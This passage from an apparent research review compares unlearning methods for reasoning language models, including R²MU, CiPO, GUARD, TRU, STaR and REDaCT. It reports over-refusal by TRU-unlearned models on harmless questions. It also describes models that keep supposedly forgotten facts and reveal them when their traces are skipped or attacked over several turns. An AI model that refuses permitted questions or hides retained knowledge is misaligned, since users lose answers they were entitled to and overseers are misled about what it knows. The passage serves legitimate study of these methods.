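In Wang and colleagues' ablation, adding LIMO to the retain set did not weaken forgetting. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 32.4% to 30.9% for the Llama model and from 31.0% to 30.7% for the Qwen model. The share of leaking traces stayed at 1.0% for the Llama model and fell from 0.8% to zero for the Qwen model. These results show no sign of a trade-off between forgetting and mathematics.

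But this was an easy case, because mathematics and hazardous biology have little in common. Retaining and forgetting are more likely to conflict when the retain set contains reasoning close to the subject being forgotten. When Zhou and colleagues tried to remove some branches of mathematics while retaining others, their retain loss also protected the targeted branches. Adding traces about harmless virology to R²MU could likewise protect knowledge of hazardous virology.

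The measurements also can't distinguish deleted knowledge from knowledge the model still has but doesn't express. R²MU's traces about hazardous questions are mostly strings such as "no, wait, no", which the judge counts as successful forgetting. Wang and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning or adversarial prompts could bring the knowledge back. If LIMO made such recovery easier, for example by preserving the model's ability to write traces, their results would not show it.

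## Unlearning that replaces or redirects the reasoning trace

R²MU can keep a model's mathematical ability nearly intact, but its loss doesn't specify what the model should write about the forgotten topic, and the result is usually garbled text. Other methods train the model to write something coherent instead, such as a reasoned refusal or a false answer with a plausible trace. This could also limit the damage to reasoning in general, because training pulls the model towards ordinary prose and has less need to push it away from its original outputs. The evidence for this is thin, since only three of the six methods below have a mathematics score reported by the researchers who proposed them.

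### Reasoning towards "I don't know"

Reasoned IDK, which Yoon and colleagues introduced with R-TOFU, trains a model to produce a reasoning trace before refusing. For each forget question, GPT-4o writes a trace that shows hesitation or confusion and reaches no answer. The model trains on this trace and a stock refusal with the ordinary prediction loss, alongside questions about retained authors. For example, one forget question asks which award Xin Lee Williams won for *The City That Crumbled*. In the replacement trace, the model recognizes neither the author nor the book, considers inventing an award, and finds nothing to base one on. The answer is "That hasn't been included in my training data."

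The forgetting scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher means that less of the forgotten material remains.

| Authors forgotten | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1 |

Utility looks steady partly because Yoon and colleagues trained each model for up to five passes and reported the last one at which utility was still at least 0.6. Reasoned IDK reached that limit after one or two passes, while the two simpler kinds of refusal training lasted two to five. The weaker forgetting on larger forget sets may also be due to the learning rate, which was five times lower there than in the 1% run.

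Li, Chen and Ding tested mathematics, which Yoon and colleagues did not, and reported a score of zero on GSM8K after unlearning. The model may already have scored zero before unlearning.

A replacement trace may also hide a fact without removing it. Yoon and colleagues made unlearned models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty trace or a single sentence saying that the question needs little thought. The models then often gave answers they had supposedly forgotten. One model, trained to put a flat refusal in its trace, seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth training pass. It still reproduced much of the forgotten material when the trace was empty, so its refusal evidently depended on writing the trace.

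### A false answer and a trace that leads to it

CiPO, the method that Li, Chen and Ding propose, replaces the fact with a falsehood. They argue that consistent refusals reveal what a developer has removed, and that a stock refusal is so unlike the model's usual output that learning it destabilises training. Their example shows how the method works:

1. A forget question asks for the full name of the male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The correct answer is Wei-Jun Chen.
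2. The original model receives the question and answer, with instructions to write a plausible wrong answer that is no longer and changes all the facts. It names Shun-Lin Kao.
3. The model receives the question again, now with Kao labelled as the true answer, and writes a short, confident trace that leads to him. The trace "confirms" Kao's date of birth and credits him with two books on leadership.
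4. In a warm-up stage, the model trains on such traces and answers with the ordinary prediction loss.
5. The current model then answers the question afresh. If it still names Chen, that output becomes the worse half of a preference pair, and the Kao trace and answer become the better half.
6. The model trains on the pair, and the next round repeats step 5 with a new output.

Write $y^+$ for the Kao version, $y^-$ for the model's current output and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a text. The preference loss, SimPO, is

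$$\ell = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - m$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $m$ is the margin by which the false version should win. Dividing by length matters because the false traces are short by design. A short text usually has a higher total probability than a long one, whatever it states.

The strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.5 at $u = 0$, 0.05 at $u = 3$ and 0.007 at $u = 5$. The updates shrink once the model clearly prefers the false version, much as they do in NPO. This should prevent the runaway growth that destroys models under GA. If the true answer reappears in a later round, the new pair makes the updates strong again. The full loss adds ordinary training on the false traces and on the retain set.

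| Authors forgotten | GSM8K | MMLU | WikiText perplexity | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 51.9% | 52 | 0.72 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.05–0.06 |
| 1% | 56.2% | 51.4% | 28 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 60.7% | 51.9% | 25 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 58.8% | 51.2% | 31 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Only the first GSM8K loss, of 5.5 points or almost three standard errors, is clearly larger than sampling noise. In that run, the model lost 9% of its GSM8K score and 2% of its above-chance MMLU score, so unlearning may have damaged reasoning slightly more than knowledge. CiPO scored 2 to 7 points higher on GSM8K than R²MU in the same study, but only the difference at 1% is clearly larger than noise.

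Fine-tuning on the invented authors had raised perplexity on ordinary prose from 15 to 52. It fell by about half after CiPO, which apparently undid some of that damage, so CiPO's GSM8K scores may reflect some repair as well as preservation.

CiPO's mediocre forgetting scores understate how much it forgets, because R-TOFU's measure counts any words shared with the correct answer as remembered knowledge. For example, CiPO's false answer about the author from Taipei gets only the name wrong, so 15 of its 17 words still match.

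In the experiment on real public figures, a model judged whether each answer was correct, which avoids this problem. Accuracy fell from 80% to 32% on the forgotten questions and rose from 79% to 81% on the retained ones. On the newer DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it fell from 82% to 34% on the forgotten questions and from 78% to 74% on the retained ones. About a third of the targeted facts therefore remained. The retained questions were also part of the training data, so these results don't show what happened to other facts.

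Li, Chen and Ding removed CiPO's components one at a time in the 1% setting. The warm-up alone kept utility high but caused almost no forgetting, so training on a false answer doesn't by itself displace the true one. Dropping the preference loss weakened forgetting most, and reusing the same outputs in every round also weakened it substantially. Skipping the warm-up, or leaving out the ordinary training on false traces, lowered both utility and forgetting in answers. Li, Chen and Ding discuss these results in terms of utility and forgetting, so the ablations don't show what protects arithmetic. The ablations also don't test whether the replacement has to be false. A refusal trace in the model's own style might have worked as well in the same loop.

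### The cost of teaching false statements

A model that learns to state one falsehood confidently may start to invent others. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, tested this on ordinary language models that had to forget real public figures. They define a retain cost,

$$C_r = \frac{\text{accuracy lost on retained questions}}{\text{accuracy lost on forgotten questions}}$$

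and also use HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucination. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last three methods train on false statements.

| Method | Forgotten questions | Retained questions | Retain cost | HaluEval, share without hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.3% | 92.1% | – | 70.8% |
| GA | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 65.7% |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 | 66.2% |
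| Refusal training | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 | 85.1% |
| Ordinary training on false passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 38.2% |
| Direct preference optimization, false passages preferred | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 | 44.9% |
| AltPO, false answers preferred | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 | 45.4% |

All three counterfactual methods made the model hallucinate far more. Refusal training appears to improve the HaluEval score, but Ye and colleagues suspect that excessive refusal raises scores on this benchmark. The two approaches differed less clearly on Mistral-7B, where training on false passages lowered the score by 11 points and a preference method that used refusals lowered it by 10.

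Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to contradictions in the training data. If one passage gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo, training on them pushes the weights in different directions. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages produced opposing gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. To remove the contradictions, they used a language model to invent one consistent false biography per person, generated 500 passages from it and discarded any that didn't match it.

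Accuracy on the forgotten questions then fell to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% with the contradictory passages, while accuracy on the retained questions stayed at about 57%. By my calculation from these figures, making the false passages consistent lowered the retain cost from 0.80 to 0.65, still more than twice that of GA.

Their main experiments didn't include CiPO, which differs from the methods they tested because it uses the model's own style, trains on a retain set and updates its preference pairs. The most similar method in the table is AltPO, which reduces retain performance the least of the three. CiPO's nearly unchanged MMLU scores also suggest that it doesn't cause widespread loss of knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the model invents facts when it writes freely.

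CiPO could also produce contradictions. The prompt it uses to generate a false answer includes only one question and its original answer, so nothing in the prompt keeps answers about the same author consistent. Running a hallucination test before and after CiPO would largely show whether this happens.

The objection concerns truthfulness more than multi-step reasoning. Ye and colleagues' main results include no mathematics. In RWKU, training on invented descriptions halved an ordinary Llama model's TriviaQA score but barely changed its BBH score, so a model can evidently become much less reliable about facts and still solve logic puzzles. But if a problem depends on recalled facts, valid reasoning from a false premise will lead to a wrong answer.

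### Distilling a refusal in the model's own style

GUARD, from Yan and colleagues, keeps the model's style without producing a false answer. The model first answers each forget question, then GPT-5.4-mini rewrites the trace and answer to remove the protected facts and end in a refusal. After unlearning, when asked for the genre of the invented author Nikolai Abilov, the model writes in its trace that the name sounds Eastern European but that this isn't enough to determine his genre. It then answers that its databases don't cover the information.

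Training on these rewrites happens in two stages. In the first, Yan and colleagues freeze the model and append a short series of trainable vectors, called guidance tokens, to the prompt. They adjust only these vectors until the frozen model produces the rewritten responses. In the second, they train a small set of added weights so that the model behaves the same way without the guidance tokens. If $g$ stands for the guidance tokens, the second loss is roughly

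$$\ell = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, g, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

calculated over the 1,000 most probable tokens at each position. The target is always the output of the original model under a different prompt, and the loss can't fall below zero. Both features should make the weight changes gentler than GA's.

Half of the second-stage data are retained examples. They come from 1,000 questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set, with reasoning traces that the original model generated. The retain set therefore contains no mathematics. The table gives scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

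| Method and material forgotten | MATH-500 | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 55% | 52% | 37% |
| GA, 5% of authors | 42% | 46% | 36% |
| Refusal training, 5% of authors | 47% | 56% | 31% |
| GUARD, 5% of authors | 53% | 54% | 34% |
| GUARD, harmful requests | 54% | 56% | 33% |

GUARD's losses on MATH-500 are within one standard error, while GA's loss is about four standard errors. A model can apparently keep its mathematical ability without any mathematics in the retain set if the forget training is gentle enough. After GUARD removed the harmful content, the MMLU score fell from 55% to 53% on this model and from 73% to 72% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so there is no sign that reasoning suffered more than knowledge.

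The starting scores warrant some caution because the "before" row is identical in both experiments, although R-TOFU requires a model that has first learned about the invented authors. The low starting score on MATH-500 may also reflect a tight length limit, which would have excluded many of the longest solutions from the test.

GUARD's forgetting scores on the Llama model were 0.83 to 0.87 for answers and 0.60 to 0.63 for reasoning traces. When an attacker spread the extraction over three turns, the answer score fell only from 0.84 to 0.78 and the trace score from 0.62 to 0.58. The replacement has to cover both the answer and the trace. Yan and colleagues report that training the guidance tokens only on the answer left trace forgetting at 0.14, and training them only on the trace left answer forgetting at 0.36.

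The method doesn't need a frontier model to write the replacement traces. When the target model rewrote its own traces, forgetting was about the same and the text was slightly less natural. The whole procedure took about 29 minutes on one A100 GPU for the smallest forget set.

### Reasoning about whether to refuse

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, use the trace to mark the boundary of what the model should forget. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), gives DeepSeek's reasoning model each forget example and a description of the forbidden subject. That model writes a trace $r$ explaining why the request falls within the subject, followed by a refusal $s$ that offers another topic. The model that has to forget then trains on

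$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, r)\right] + \alpha L_{GD}$$

with gradient difference at a weight of $\alpha = 0.1$. The models in the study are ordinary language models, so Liao and colleagues added think and answer tokens to their vocabularies. TRU thus teaches a model to write traces and to refuse at the same time.

In TRU, training on reasoning traces as well as refusals helps the model keep answering harmless questions. In an ablation, a model trained on the refusals alone declined to explain a term from Tendai Buddhism, saying the question contained sensitive biological information. The model trained with the traces answered it. After unlearning hazardous biology, the version without traces scored 0.15 on a ten-point scale for how specifically it answered harmless questions, compared with 2.56 for full TRU. Refusals also depend on how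 the forbidden subject is described. A model trained with "personal information" as the subject refused to give the year of the first iPhone, but one trained with "author profile" reasoned towards 2007.

Even with traces, models unlearned with TRU refuse too much. After forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the TOFU authors, the model's specificity on world facts was 4.2, 3.7 and 1.2, down from 8.6. When TRU and RMU were used to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, accuracy on the hazardous questions was similar, at about 33% and 31%, but MMLU accuracy was 45.8% after TRU and 57.1% after RMU.

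Liao and colleagues report GSM8K scores after the 5% run: 42.3% for TRU, 47.1% for RMU, 44.1% for NPO, 3.9% for gradient difference and 0.2% for GA. Adding the reasoned refusals to gradient difference evidently prevented a collapse. They give no score from before unlearning, so the remaining damage is unknown. They name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the TOFU model in the text but Zephyr-7B above the TOFU results, so it is hard to find a suitable starting score elsewhere.

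### Filtering the trace as the model writes it

Two methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is answering. *STaR* (Zhou, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the STAR-1 safety data, first uses a classifier to estimate whether a question concerns the forget set. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it finds the most similar forget example, extracts its key phrases and adds a safety instruction to the prompt.

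As the model writes, STaR lowers the raw scores of tokens that resemble a forbidden phrase. It sets a token's score to minus infinity if the token would complete such a phrase, so a model that had written "Wei-Jun" could not add "Chen". It then checks several complete candidate responses. If one still seems sensitive, STaR bans the tokens responsible and generates again. If a response is safe but incoherent, STaR replaces it with a stock refusal.

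REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's method, checks the reasoning trace as the model writes it and regenerates from the first leak onward, so it can keep the reasoning before the leak.

Unrelated reasoning should survive both methods, because without an alarm the original model writes its usual solution. If a fraction $q$ of mathematics problems sets off a false alarm, accuracy becomes

$$a_{\text{after}} = (1-q)\,a_{\text{before}} + q\,a_{\text{alarm}}$$

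If 2% of questions set off a false alarm and the model refused to answer each of them, a score of 90% would fall to 88.2%. Blocking tokens could do subtler harm than refusing, and may have done so when Zhao, Luo and colleagues blocked the names of algorithms.

A filter that checks the trace repeatedly is more likely to interrupt a long solution by mistake. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a solution with 100 checks would have a 9.5% chance of being interrupted, even though the model itself is undamaged. The model may still reach the answer if it can resume its solution afterwards. R-MUSE, which steers activations, also has to recognise which questions to act on, but its gate decides this before the answer begins.

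The added computation also depends on how many questions are flagged. If a filter in STaR's style generated four candidates twice, a flagged question would need eight responses instead of one. With 2% of questions flagged, the average would be 1.14 responses per question, plus the computation for the classifier. Checking traces also adds computation on harmless questions, unless an earlier filter has let them through. GUARD adds computation once, during training, and none when the model answers.

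Neither method changes the weights, so the knowledge stays in them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the filter in place, but anyone who obtains the weights can leave it out. This makes filtering a poor fit for openly released models and for any erasure request that requires removing the data.

Zhou, Cong and colleagues ran all their experiments on R-TOFU, and Maccoby and Wang's utility score includes no mathematics. The claim that filtering preserves multi-step reasoning is therefore based on how the methods work and has not been tested directly.

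### Which results are comparable

CiPO and GUARD have the best evidence on mathematics, but their scores don't show which preserves mathematical ability better, because one has results on GSM8K and the other on MATH-500, from different starting models. Both studies also test R²MU, but it removed about half as much knowledge in Li, Chen and Ding's runs as in Yan and colleagues' runs on the Llama model, so the methods' leads over R²MU aren't directly comparable.

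TRU's forgetting scores are even harder to compare with the rest because Liao and colleagues count refusals to answer questions about real authors as successful forgetting on TOFU, while R-TOFU counts correct answers to such questions as retained knowledge. A refusal can therefore raise TRU's forgetting score but lower a retention score on R-TOFU.

| Method | Models | Material forgotten | Mathematics test by its authors | Where comparison fails |
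|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned IDK | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | invented authors | none | no mathematics score to compare |
| CiPO | the same, plus DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B for real people | invented authors, real people | GSM8K, for invented authors only | with GUARD: different test and starting model |
| GUARD | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen-14B | invented authors, harmful requests | MATH-500, on the Llama model only | with CiPO: different test and starting model |
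| TRU | ordinary Llama and Zephyr models | invented authors, hazardous knowledge, books, news | GSM8K, with no score from before unlearning | with all the others: ordinary models and a different definition of forgetting |
| STaR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | invented authors | none | no mathematics score to compare |
| REDaCT | DeepSeek distillations with 7 and 8 billion parameters | invented authors | none | no mathematics score to compare |
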